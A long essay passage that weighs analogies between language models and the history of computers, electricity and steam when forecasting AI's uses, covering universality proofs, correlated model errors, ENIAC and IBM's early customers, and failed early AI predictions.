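Even writers who say nobody can know the future tend to make forecasts. Shaywitz argues that nobody has any real idea at the outset how a transformative technology will develop. He then predicts that generative AI's full benefits will take time and that it is unlikely to replace most workers, partly because factories took decades to make good use of electricity. These guesses are reasonable, but they rely on comparing AI with earlier technologies.

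The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reaches a similar conclusion about energy, where forecasts have been "spectacularly wrong". The Department of Energy had expected the United States to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but it had 98. The Academy argues that companies and governments still need forecasts to prepare for the future, or at least a thorough understanding of what forecasts can't do. It recommends stating a forecast's assumptions and then separately considering the surprises that could overturn it.

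Forecasters would need to choose historical cases that match the kind of claim they are making about AI. The limits of coal-fired boilers are relevant to how capable AI might become, and supersonic airliners to how widely people will use it.

Researchers should also choose the cases by what people could see at the time. A fair sample would include nuclear power as it looked in 1975 and mobile phones as they looked in 1980. Nanotechnology would be useful too, because Graham and Iacopetta (2008) used patents to argue that it shared characteristics with general-purpose technologies before anyone knew how important it would become. Researchers could then count how many of these technologies kept growing, and for how long. The sample would be small and people would argue about what belonged in it, but it would at least include some failures.

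Finally, forecasters should base their margins of error on how wrong earlier forecasts were. The forecast of American nuclear capacity for 1980 rose from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to 151 in 1971, then fell to 102 by 1974. Goodman and Krymm reported these swings, yet the lowest forecast they printed for world capacity in 2000 was 2,450 gigawatts, about seven times the actual figure. Forecasters who expect AI to follow the path of computers or electricity should allow for errors at least that large.

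## Is a language model general-purpose in the way a computer is?

A forecaster who wants to learn about AI from the history of computing needs a reason to think that a language model is the same kind of machine as a computer. The comparison depends more on how much effort it takes to give the machine a new task, and how far people can rely on the result, than on universality, a mathematical property that computers have. Since 2023, researchers have proved that several language models have it too. But spreadsheets and some card games also have it, so it can't support the comparison by itself.

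### Turing's universal machine

In the 1930s, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. The mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, imagined such a person working on squared paper. He supposed that the person can see only a limited number of squares at once and has a limited number of states of mind. The person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and their current state of mind.

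Turing argued that a machine could do the same work with a tape divided into squares, a set of internal states and a table of rules. Each rule covers one state and one symbol. It determines what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two numbers with six rules. It represents each number as a row of 1s, with one extra so that zero can be written as a single 1. To add 3 and 4, the tape starts with four 1s, a blank and five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, fills the blank with a 1 and then erases the first remaining 1. That leaves eight 1s, which represent 7. This machine can only add, and multiplying would take a different table of rules and so a different machine.

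Turing's universal machine removes the need to build a new machine for each job. He found a way to write any machine's rules as a string of letters. For example, "in state 2, on a blank square, write the first symbol, move right and enter state 3" becomes DAADDCRDAAA. The universal machine has a fixed table of its own, but its tape holds the rules of the machine it is imitating, followed by a running record of what that machine would be doing. It then repeats a cycle:

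1. It reads the latest entry in the record to find the other machine's state and the symbol in view.
2. It searches the list of rules for the one that matches.
3. It writes a new entry in the record, with the changes that the rule requires.

Anyone who wants a different job done only has to put different rules on the tape. Stored-program computers use the same idea.

If Turing was right about what a person with pencil and paper can do, this one machine can carry out any procedure that anyone can spell out step by step. Turing's assumption, known as the Church–Turing thesis, cannot be formally proved, but nearly all computer scientists accept it.

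The guarantee does not provide the procedure for doing a job. With enough memory and time, a computer of 1950 could have run a modern translation program, but nobody then knew how to write one. The guarantee also leaves open how long a job will take, and real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing's machine with its endless tape. Some jobs are impossible for any machine. Turing proved, for instance, that no machine can correctly determine, for every machine described to it, whether that machine will ever print a 0.

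### Proofs about language models

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed number of layers and then produces one token. Each layer works on all the text at once. If the model has to answer immediately, a hard question gets as many layers as an easy one. This is a problem for tasks where each step depends on the previous one, such as following a chain of a thousand cross-references through documents.

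A model can get round this by writing intermediate steps before it answers, because it reads each token it writes along with the original question. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such steps add. The proofs behind the table idealise the model in slightly different ways.

| Intermediate tokens the model may write | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
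| None | Only those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| Very few (the logarithm of the input's length) | Still only those |
| About as many as the input contains | All those that take time proportional to the input's length, and none that need more than about its square |
| Any fixed power of the input's length | Exactly those that a computer can solve in time proportional to some fixed power of the input's length |
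| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The limit in the first row depends on the conjecture that fixed-depth circuits are much weaker than ordinary computers. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The intermediate tokens serve as the squared paper. To imitate a Turing machine, the model writes down the symbol written, the move and the new state at each step. To read the current square, it adds up the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what the machine wrote.

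Other researchers have used models that companies had already built. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory that held both data and prompts. In each cycle, a simple program fetched a prompt, inserted the data it referred to and sent it to the model. The model's reply determined what to change in the memory and which prompt came next. The model acted as the processor, as in Karpathy's later comparison.

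Schuurmans used this set-up to simulate a small universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. The machine's table has only 30 entries, so he could check the model's reply in every possible case. He also kept the surrounding program too simple to do the computing itself. He noted that without the external memory, the model could read only a limited amount of text and so could not be universal.

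Later proofs used the model's own growing output in place of a separate memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) gave such a proof for a released version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same for Meta's Llama 4 in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. The model repeatedly reads two symbols near the start of a long string and adds one or two to the end. It has to follow 1,857 rules without a mistake. The researchers used automated trial and error to find a prompt that achieved this, feeding back the rules that the model had got wrong.

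They then repeated the exercise with small, untrained networks. They left each network's random weights unchanged and trained a code that translated the symbols into inputs the network already responded to correctly. This worked for several network designs once the network was large enough. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a language model can already compute before it is trained, and that training adds what they call programmability, which means that people can easily find a prompt for what they want.

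Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a more general result about prompts. They designed a single transformer that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt, and each function's prompt works for all its inputs. The transformer is also reasonably fast, needing 20 million tokens, give or take a constant factor, for a job that takes a computer a million steps. But they designed it by hand, and its prompts are programs in a tiny language with seven kinds of instruction, such as "move left" and "write 1". The result is therefore not evidence that every job has an English prompt, or that anyone could find it.

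Speed is a problem in some of the other proofs. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended universality to transformers whose attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, is the kind real models use. But this construction slows down exponentially, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. If each additional step doubled the number of tokens, a 50-step calculation would need about a quadrillion of them. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the slowdown with numbers about as coarse as those in real models, but their transformer has to get slightly larger as the calculation gets longer. They also warn that a transformer may be able to represent a method that it would never learn in training.

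Not everyone accepts that language models are universal. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) states that "No LLM is Turing complete", because any fixed model has a limited number of possible configurations, while a Turing machine has no such limit. This is strictly true, but it is equally true of a laptop, whose memory is also limited, and Turing's clerk needed paper too. The proofs of universality concern a model together with as much text as it needs to write, while the objection concerns the model alone, so the two sides don't really disagree about the mathematics.

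### Why universality is cheap

A universal machine needs only a small table of rules, a way to apply them repeatedly and unlimited room to write. Many systems that people don't usually think of as computers meet these conditions. *Magic* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to embed any Turing machine in a game of Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game. After the set-up, neither player has a real choice, and the first player wins if and only if the machine eventually stops. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) shows that a newer card game is also universal.

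Universality alone is not enough to predict eighty years of new uses. The untrained networks of Lewandowski and colleagues are universal, and so is the card game Magic, which nobody uses for practical work such as running a payroll.

Excel, by contrast, spread through offices for decades before its formulas were universal, because people found it easy to specify what they wanted in a spreadsheet. The formulas became universal only after December 2020, when Microsoft announced LAMBDA, a feature that lets users define their own functions. According to Microsoft Research, Excel was already the world's most widely used programming language, with about ten times as many people writing formulas as programming in C, C++, C#, Java and Python combined.

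### The effort of specifying a task

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when a language model fails at a task, the prompt is in principle at fault, since a prompt exists for anything computable. That doesn't help a user who can't find the prompt. They needed an automated search to find their own, which made Llama 4 follow tiny mechanical rules that an ordinary computer can follow far faster. Their idea of programmability is the useful part of the argument, because it draws attention to how much effort it takes to get a task done.

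Suppose the law firm wants to compare its two sets of accounts every month. A programmer needs ten hours to write and test a program, which then runs by itself. With a language model, the bookkeeper spends five minutes each month writing the request and 20 minutes checking the answer. The program saves time only after two years. If the firm makes the comparison only once, or changes it every few months, using the language model is much less work.

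Tim Xiao compares language models with computers in *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Problem Solvers* and points out that ordinary language is accessible but ambiguous. The request "Check the client costs" doesn't specify what to do with a court fee that two clients share, or whether to correct a mistake or only report it. A programmer has to settle such questions in advance, while a bookkeeper can leave them to the model, which may settle them differently each month. Spelling everything out makes the request longer, until writing it takes nearly as much thought as writing a program.

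Programmers also have a manual that lists what each instruction does, so they can often work out what a program will do before they run it. Language models have no such manual, and people mostly find out what a prompt does by trying it.

For some tasks, though, such as recognising oddly worded entries, nobody can write a complete set of rules, so an ordinary program can't replace a request to a language model. A model can also write a program for the exact parts of a job and run it on an ordinary computer, so the user gets a dependable calculation from an easy request. In this way, language models extend the computer's generality to people who can't program and to tasks that can't be reduced to exact rules. That is a better reason than universality to expect people to find many new uses for them, provided that checking the results doesn't take up the time saved.

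### Failing valves and shared mistakes

The first electronic computers were unreliable too. ENIAC, completed in 1945, had about 18,000 valves (glass tubes that worked as switches), and one failed every day or two. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that engineers could in principle build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by carrying each signal on several lines and taking a majority vote among them. The parts that count the votes can also fail, so the voting has to be repeated throughout the machine. The method also requires each part to work most of the time already.

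The same idea seems to suit language models. Take three answers to a yes-or-no question, each wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two answers are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five answers would cut it to about 0.9%.

This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose all three models get the same 5% of questions wrong, and the rest of their errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. Even with a thousand such models, the majority would still get that shared 5% wrong.

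*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If ρ is the correlation between errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, then N answers are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example with traps, ρ is about 0.47. Three answers are therefore worth about one and a half, and a thousand are worth just over two.

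Real models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily make voting more useful.

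*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Part of the difference probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. But at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, and the correct answer was often outvoted.

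Voting helps more when the wrong answers differ from each other. A long sum can go wrong in many ways, so the wrong answers split the vote. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school maths problems from sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer. Voting among models chosen to differ from each other also helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, though on one typical test the number fell only from 9.9 to 9.0 per hundred questions.

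A shared mistake is more like a bug in a program than a failed valve. Three computers running the same faulty payroll program will agree on the wrong pay, and von Neumann's method won't help. A different kind of check might, such as comparing the total with the bank statement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise recommends examining the models' reasoning instead of just counting their answers.

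The accounting test described earlier shows both kinds of failure in 2026. Models sometimes got a task fully right on one attempt and wrong on another, and repeated attempts with a good check could reduce this inconsistency. On most tasks, though, all eight attempts failed, so there was no fully correct answer to select. Engineers eventually made computer hardware so reliable that most users never think about it. Language models are still far from that level of reliability on work of this kind, and even small error rates matter in long tasks because errors add up.

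### No lasting learning from work

A computer keeps whatever its users save. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Whatever the model works out during a job is lost afterwards unless other software stores it as text and gives it back to the model later.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, written when OpenAI released o3 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a system of this design could not gain new skills from experience without further training. They called learning on the job an open research problem. Agents such as OpenClaw now keep information between jobs, but storing notes is not the same as learning a skill. If an agent discovers that the law firm records courier fees as client costs, a note will help it next month. But an experienced bookkeeper also develops a sense of which entries to double-check, which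 is much harder to write down.

Notes also have to be short enough to read. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small models to solve Sudoku puzzles by a standard search method. Models that regularly replaced their working with a summary solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their working failed once it got too long. A Sudoku summary can hold everything the next step needs, but in an office somebody has to guess which details will matter later.

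Early computers did not learn from their work either. A machine that had run the payroll a hundred times did it no better the next time unless somebody had written a better program. Language models' lack of lasting learning therefore doesn't count against comparing them with computers. It counts more against treating agents as a new supply of workers, because new employees usually become much more useful as they learn how a firm operates.

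## How the uses of computers grew after 1945

Within about twenty years of 1945, the uses of electronic computers had grown from calculating artillery tables to keeping company accounts and handling airline bookings. The claim that AI is in its 1960s relies on this history, so it helps to know what made the new uses possible and how well people at the time predicted them.

### Human computers

In 1915 Sallie Pero, who had a master's degree in mathematics, joined the telephone company AT&T as a computer. People with that job title did long calculations for engineers, astronomers and government offices, as Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes. They used printed tables, slide rules and desk calculators.

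Calculators sped up the work without changing it much. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reproduces a 1909 comparison by the calculator company Burroughs, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine. Thirty years later, many people still calculated by hand. The largest computing organisation in the world was then the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, which Communications of the ACM describes as a make-work scheme for unemployed clerks and bookkeepers. According to The Christian Science Monitor, it had more than 300 human computers in 1940, half of whom used pencil and paper.

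The project's mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, in effect wrote programs for people to run, splitting each long calculation into steps so simple that many people with only basic arithmetic could work on them at the same time.

### ENIAC and its cables

The US Army needed a great deal of this work. Gunners aimed using printed firing tables, which allowed for wind, temperature and the target's position, and somebody had to calculate the shell's path for each case. Weik (1961) estimates in *The ENIAC Story* that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate one 60-second trajectory. (Smithsonian magazine gives 30 to 40 hours for the calculation by hand.) A differential analyser, a mechanical device with rotating shafts, took 15 minutes. ENIAC took 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time.

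The Army signed the first ENIAC contract in June 1943 for $61,700 and eventually paid $486,804. It accepted the finished machine in July 1946, too late to use it in the war.

ENIAC calculated quickly, but setting it up could take weeks. If the set-up took three 40-hour weeks, one person could have calculated six trajectories in that time, so ENIAC was much better suited to thousands of trajectories than to a handful. It suited firing tables, which required solving the same equations many times.

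The set-up took so long because ENIAC had no central list of instructions. It was a collection of separate units, including 20 that could each hold a ten-digit number and add to it. To make the machine multiply after adding, the operators ran a cable between the units and set the switches on each. The pulses on these cables had only one meaning, which Haigh, Priestley and Rope translate as "Go!" in *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”*. They also quote a member of the ENIAC team who compared setting up each job to designing a new special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts. Six women did most of this work at first, some of whom had calculated trajectories for the Army.

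In 1947 John von Neumann saw that his colleagues could use ENIAC's existing parts to build a more flexible machine. They worked out how to wire it once to recognise a fixed list of instructions, each with a two-digit code. A programmer could then enter a new sequence of codes on banks of dials originally meant for tables of numbers. ENIAC could no longer carry out several operations at once, but people could change its job much more quickly. Haigh and colleagues judge that by the end of 1948 it was both the fastest computer in the world and the easiest to program.

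On 12 April 1948 ENIAC began running an 840-instruction program that simulated neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. Many textbooks date the stored-program computer to June of that year, when a machine in Manchester ran a 17-line test that, unlike ENIAC's program, produced no new knowledge. The Manchester machine kept its program in memory that it could rewrite, whereas ENIAC read its program from dials that it couldn't change. Shustek (2016), in *Programming the ENIAC*, doubts that this difference makes ENIAC any less of a modern computer, since many small processors today also keep their programs in memory they can't change.

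Scientists used ENIAC for weather prediction, cosmic-ray studies and wind-tunnel design before the Army switched it off in 1955. Weik recalls that nobody used an electronic computer for a commercial problem until about 1951.

### IBM's customers

IBM developed its first commercial electronic computer under the name Defense Calculator, then renamed it the 701. It built only nineteen (*The machine that built IBM*, 2026). It sold nearly 2,000 of a smaller model, the 650, between 1954 and 1962 (*Era 1 and Era 2 Breakthroughs and Failures*). The 1401, a later machine that used transistors, was the first mainframe to sell more than 10,000 units (*Historical Interlude*, 2014).

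Businesses also replaced the military as the main customers for IBM's computers. Dylan Matthews's *We've been wrong about new technology before. Are we wrong about AI?* (Vox Future Perfect, 2025) takes its IBM revenue figures from *Building IBM*, a book by the company veteran Emerson Pugh. In 1955 IBM's computer business earned $47 million from SAGE, an air-defence system for North America, $35 million from other military projects, and $12 million, about 13% of the total, from programmable computers for businesses. By 1958 business computers brought in as much as SAGE, and a year later as much as all the military projects combined. By 1963 they accounted for most of IBM's US revenue from all products.

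Other accounts give the military an even larger share at the start. According to IBM's history, SAGE provided 80% of the company's computing revenue from 1952 to 1955, which is hard to reconcile with Pugh's figure of half for 1955. Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, puts the US Air Force's share at over half for the 1950s. In all of these accounts, IBM depended on military money when it learned to build computers.

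Matthews imagines an IBM researcher in 1956 who studies the 1955 figures and reports that computers will matter mainly for the Cold War. He used the example to argue that early use can be a bad guide to later use, just after OpenAI and Anthropic had published large studies of how people use their models. But a real researcher could have made a better forecast. IBM was the world's leading maker of punched-card machines, which companies had used for decades to keep accounts, and it was a fairly safe guess that some of these customers would want a faster machine for the same work.

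It would have been much harder to guess that a system for spotting Soviet bombers would lead to a new way of selling airline tickets.

### The cost of a calculation

The usual explanation for this growth is that computing got cheaper. Nordhaus measured the fall in cost from hand calculation in 1850 to personal computers in 2006. His unit is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He measured the oldest devices by how long they took to add and later ones by more demanding tests, which by 2000 included chess and weather modelling, and linked the results into one series.

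Nordhaus estimates that a calculation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand, after adjusting for inflation. Nearly all of the fall came after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and inventors had taken a long time to get that far. The table converts his estimated trends into ordinary percentages.

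| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of a calculation | How many times cheaper after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% | 1.1 |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 91 |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 70 |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 38 |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 9 |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 1,700 |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 440 |

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the fall has continued since, though more slowly from the mid-2010s. They took new kinds of chip and rented computing into account.

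Nordhaus notes that his series excludes the costs and benefits of software, input and output devices, and network connections, and that it ignores size and reliability. It therefore measures how cheaply machines calculate, not how many kinds of job they can do. As a check, he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. By this simple test the machine was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion on the full index. The similar results support the index, but they also mean that a machine that could only add and multiply would have scored about as well as one that could also play chess and edit photographs.

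From 1975 to 1985, the cost of a calculation fell by only 19% a year, the slowest decline of any decade in the table. Yet this was when people first bought computers for themselves. The Apple I appeared in 1976 and the IBM PC in 1981. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine of the 1980s was only about twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, though each calculation cost about a twelfth as much. Manufacturers seem to have used much of the progress to make computers small and cheap instead of fast. For somebody who wanted a computer at home, the price of the cheapest useful machine mattered more than the price of a calculation.

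Businesses had gone through something similar slightly earlier. According to the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, the minicomputers of the 1970s were the size of large refrigerators but relatively cheap, and people used them in many places where nobody could have justified a mainframe.

### Programs, screens and telephone lines

Some uses needed little besides faster hardware. In 1950 a team that included von Neumann produced the first weather forecast by electronic computer. ENIAC took 24 hours to calculate the weather 24 hours ahead, according to History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoft & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast by Electronic Computer*. The forecast was therefore finished too late to be useful. A machine ten times as fast could have run the same calculation in under two and a half hours, leaving most of a day's warning.

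Even if ENIAC had been a million times faster, it could not have handled airline bookings. It could hold only twenty numbers in its electronic memory, it took in data on punched cards, and a travel agent in another city had no way to reach it. Airlines needed machines that could keep a large record up to date while many people consulted it from a distance.

In the SAGE air-defence system, radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to 27 centres, where a computer combined the reports into a picture of the sky. Operators watched this picture on screens and selected aircraft by pointing a light gun at them. IBM traces several later products to this work, including Sabre, the first online reservation system for airlines. IBM also gained experience with magnetic core memory, which was faster and held more than earlier kinds, and used it in its commercial machines.

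The whole SAGE system cost about $8 billion by the usual estimate, and no airline would have spent that much to find out whether such a system could work. History of Computer Communications points out that engineers had designed SAGE to detect bombers, so it was out of date almost at once, when the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States in August 1957. SAGE's screens, modems and memory turned out to be more useful than its air defence.

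New programming languages made computers easier to program. With IBM's Fortran, developed in the mid-1950s, an engineer could write something close to a formula, and the computer translated it into machine code. Dorothy Vaughan had led a group of Black women who did calculations at the Virginia laboratory that became part of NASA. When electronic machines arrived, she learned Fortran and helped other women move from calculating to programming. They already knew how to break a problem into steps, and Fortran let them use that knowledge on a machine.

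These improvements depended on each other, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the expansion. Screens would have been little use on a machine that took weeks to set up, and a telephone line was no use to somebody whose computer could hold only twenty numbers. The need for several improvements matters to the comparison with AI. Someone in 1950 who foresaw only the whole fall in Nordhaus's series could reasonably have predicted that computers would mainly bring excellent weather forecasts and very accurate artillery.

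Hand calculation also lasted longer than the speed of the new machines would suggest. A handbook of mathematical functions, full of printed tables for people calculating by hand, came out in 1964 and sold over a million copies. Smithsonian magazine dates the end of hand calculation as a common practice to the 1980s, while The Christian Science Monitor reports that machines did nearly all calculation by the 1960s. Both may be right if a few large laboratories did most of the world's arithmetic by machine while many smaller ones still worked by hand.

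### Promises of thinking machines

In November 1957, the economist Herbert Simon gave an address at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" these would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

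Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found valuable. They also forecast that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. One chess expert recalls in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he had read about the program behind the chess forecast and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess".

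Eight months later the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The machine was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed at Cornell. It had 400 light sensors and sorted images by giving different weights to their signals. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a film from the 1960s in which a researcher teaches it to tell men from women. He shows it a face and flicks a switch to mark its answer right or wrong. When it mistakes George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman because of his hair, the researcher marks the answer wrong.

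Rosenblatt (1961) later blamed newspapers for the publicity, saying they had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One in Oklahoma had announced a Frankenstein monster. But his own article in his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958), had promised a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", even though the man with the switches was training it.

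In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Progress was much slower than this, and some funders lost patience. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued in a report for the British government that methods that worked on simple problems did not scale up to real ones. AI research in Britain then shrank dramatically, according to *A Brief History of AI*. Researchers also became less ambitious. By 1977 a leading textbook listed making computers more useful as one of the field's main goals, and mentions of human-like intelligence were disappearing from such books, according to Communications of the ACM.

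AI's loss of funding did not hold back ordinary computing. Minicomputers and the first personal computers spread in the same decade, because people wanted them for doing accounts, controlling equipment and writing letters.

### What became of the promises

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
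| A computer will prove an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Arguably met in 1996, beyond dispute by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | 1957 | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of programs | 1957 | 1967 | Not met |
| A machine will recognise its surroundings without human training | 1958 | Soon | Recognition largely met in the 2010s, usually with human training |
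| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Not met |

Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true about thirty years late, despite Dreyfus's doubts. AGIRecord notes that the best programs were still well below master level in 1968.

The date for the theorem depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, though few people outside the field had heard of it.

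Rosenblatt chose a better method than his critics realised, and anyone who had concluded in 1975 that neural networks were a dead end would have made a bigger mistake than he did. The perceptron imitated only a single brain cell, but later researchers connected many such units in layers. In the late 1980s a team at Bell Labs trained a network of this kind to read handwritten postcodes. Larger networks came later because they needed training examples from the internet and the computing power of graphics chips. The Open University's *From boom to bust* lists speech recognition, image recognition and translation among their uses today. Language models are also neural networks.

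People repeatedly predicted machine intelligence too early, while computers spread further into ordinary work than most of them had pictured. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, because Simon and the others put dates on their forecasts. The evidence for the second is a fictional researcher at IBM and a general lack of predictions in 1950 of uses such as online ticket sales. Some people did see a business market early. Eckert and Mauchly, who designed ENIAC, later built the UNIVAC, which was reaching customers about 20 months before the first IBM 701.

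Simon and Newell's address suggests why both mistakes were easy to make. They acknowledged, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), that people had so far used computers mainly for well-structured problems, and they expected the next advance to come from tackling ill-structured ones. But offices still had many well-structured problems that nobody had yet given to a computer. Booking a seat, for example, requires a reliable list and a fast way to change it, but no intelligence. Computers could therefore spread for decades on jobs like this while machine intelligence made almost no progress.

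Simon forecast progress decades too early, but this is weak evidence that today's forecasts are also too early, because language models have almost the opposite strengths to those computers. It is better evidence that a forecaster can know the best programs first-hand and be right about the direction of progress, but still be wrong about the timing by decades.

### Giant brains and obedient tools

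When the Army unveiled ENIAC in 1946, newspapers called it a "giant brain". In 1950 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote that ENIAC functioned in an "alarmingly human" way, according to heise online's *World Computer Day*. After CBS televised a UNIVAC predicting the 1952 presidential election, the public began calling any computer a "UNIVAC". People even called the IBM 701 "IBM's UNIVAC", according to History of Computer Communications.

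The talk of brains was good publicity, but it also frightened people. In *The Desk Set*, a romantic comedy that opened on Broadway in 1955, an engineer studies how the four women in a broadcasting company's research department work, without telling them why. In *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, Mangrum (2025) reads the play as a response to the fear that "electronic brains" would take people's jobs.

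Companies selling computers to offices had good reason to calm this fear, because the managers ordering them did not want a machine that might outthink them. IBM came to stress that a computer was a very fast tool that did only what its programmers told it to do. This was accurate for a payroll program but less so for the perceptron, whose answers depended on its training examples. The older habit of describing computers as thinking machines never fully disappeared. In February 2026, Penn Today's *Penn's ENIAC, world's first electronic computer, turns 80* described ENIAC as a machine that people had "taught to think and choose".

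The idea that computers only follow instructions is older than electronics. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she thought it could be used for more than arithmetic. If somebody could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form, she suggested, the engine might compose elaborate music. She saw how widely people might use such a machine a century before anyone had one.

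Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950, in the paper that proposed the imitation game, where a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He pointed out that her lack of evidence for machines that could do more was not evidence that nobody could ever build one. To the related claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, he replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do, since people who write a set of rules do not automatically know everything that follows from it.

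He also suggested a way round the objection. People could write a simple program that could learn, and then educate it like a child, instead of writing one with an adult's abilities. He expected that its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. This describes a language model fairly well, but not the computers that IBM sold to businesses in the 1960s.

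## What steam, electricity and computing show about long expansions

In 1987, four decades after ENIAC, the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economic historians replied that steam and electricity had also taken a long time to make workers more productive. People now cite steam, electricity and computing as evidence that AI is near the start of a long expansion.

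A technology can expand for decades because more people use it for what it already does, or because it becomes able to do new things. The economic record contains much less evidence of the second kind of expansion.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, when mines were already using Thomas Newcomen's cruder engine. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, by the economic historian Crafts (2003), gives figures for Britain in the years that followed. The first cost is for a mine, and the rest are for a typical Lancashire textile mill.

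| Year | Steam power (horsepower) | Water power (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

Steam took 61 years from Watt's patent to match water power, and it got no cheaper in the last thirty of those years. High-pressure engines burned much less coal than Watt's low-pressure ones, but they needed stronger boilers and were not economical for textile mills until the early 1840s. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. High pressure cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth.

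Crafts estimated steam's effect on the economy using growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. From 1850 to 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but income from steam engines was only about 1.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.06 percentage points a year. The falling cost of steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways added 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

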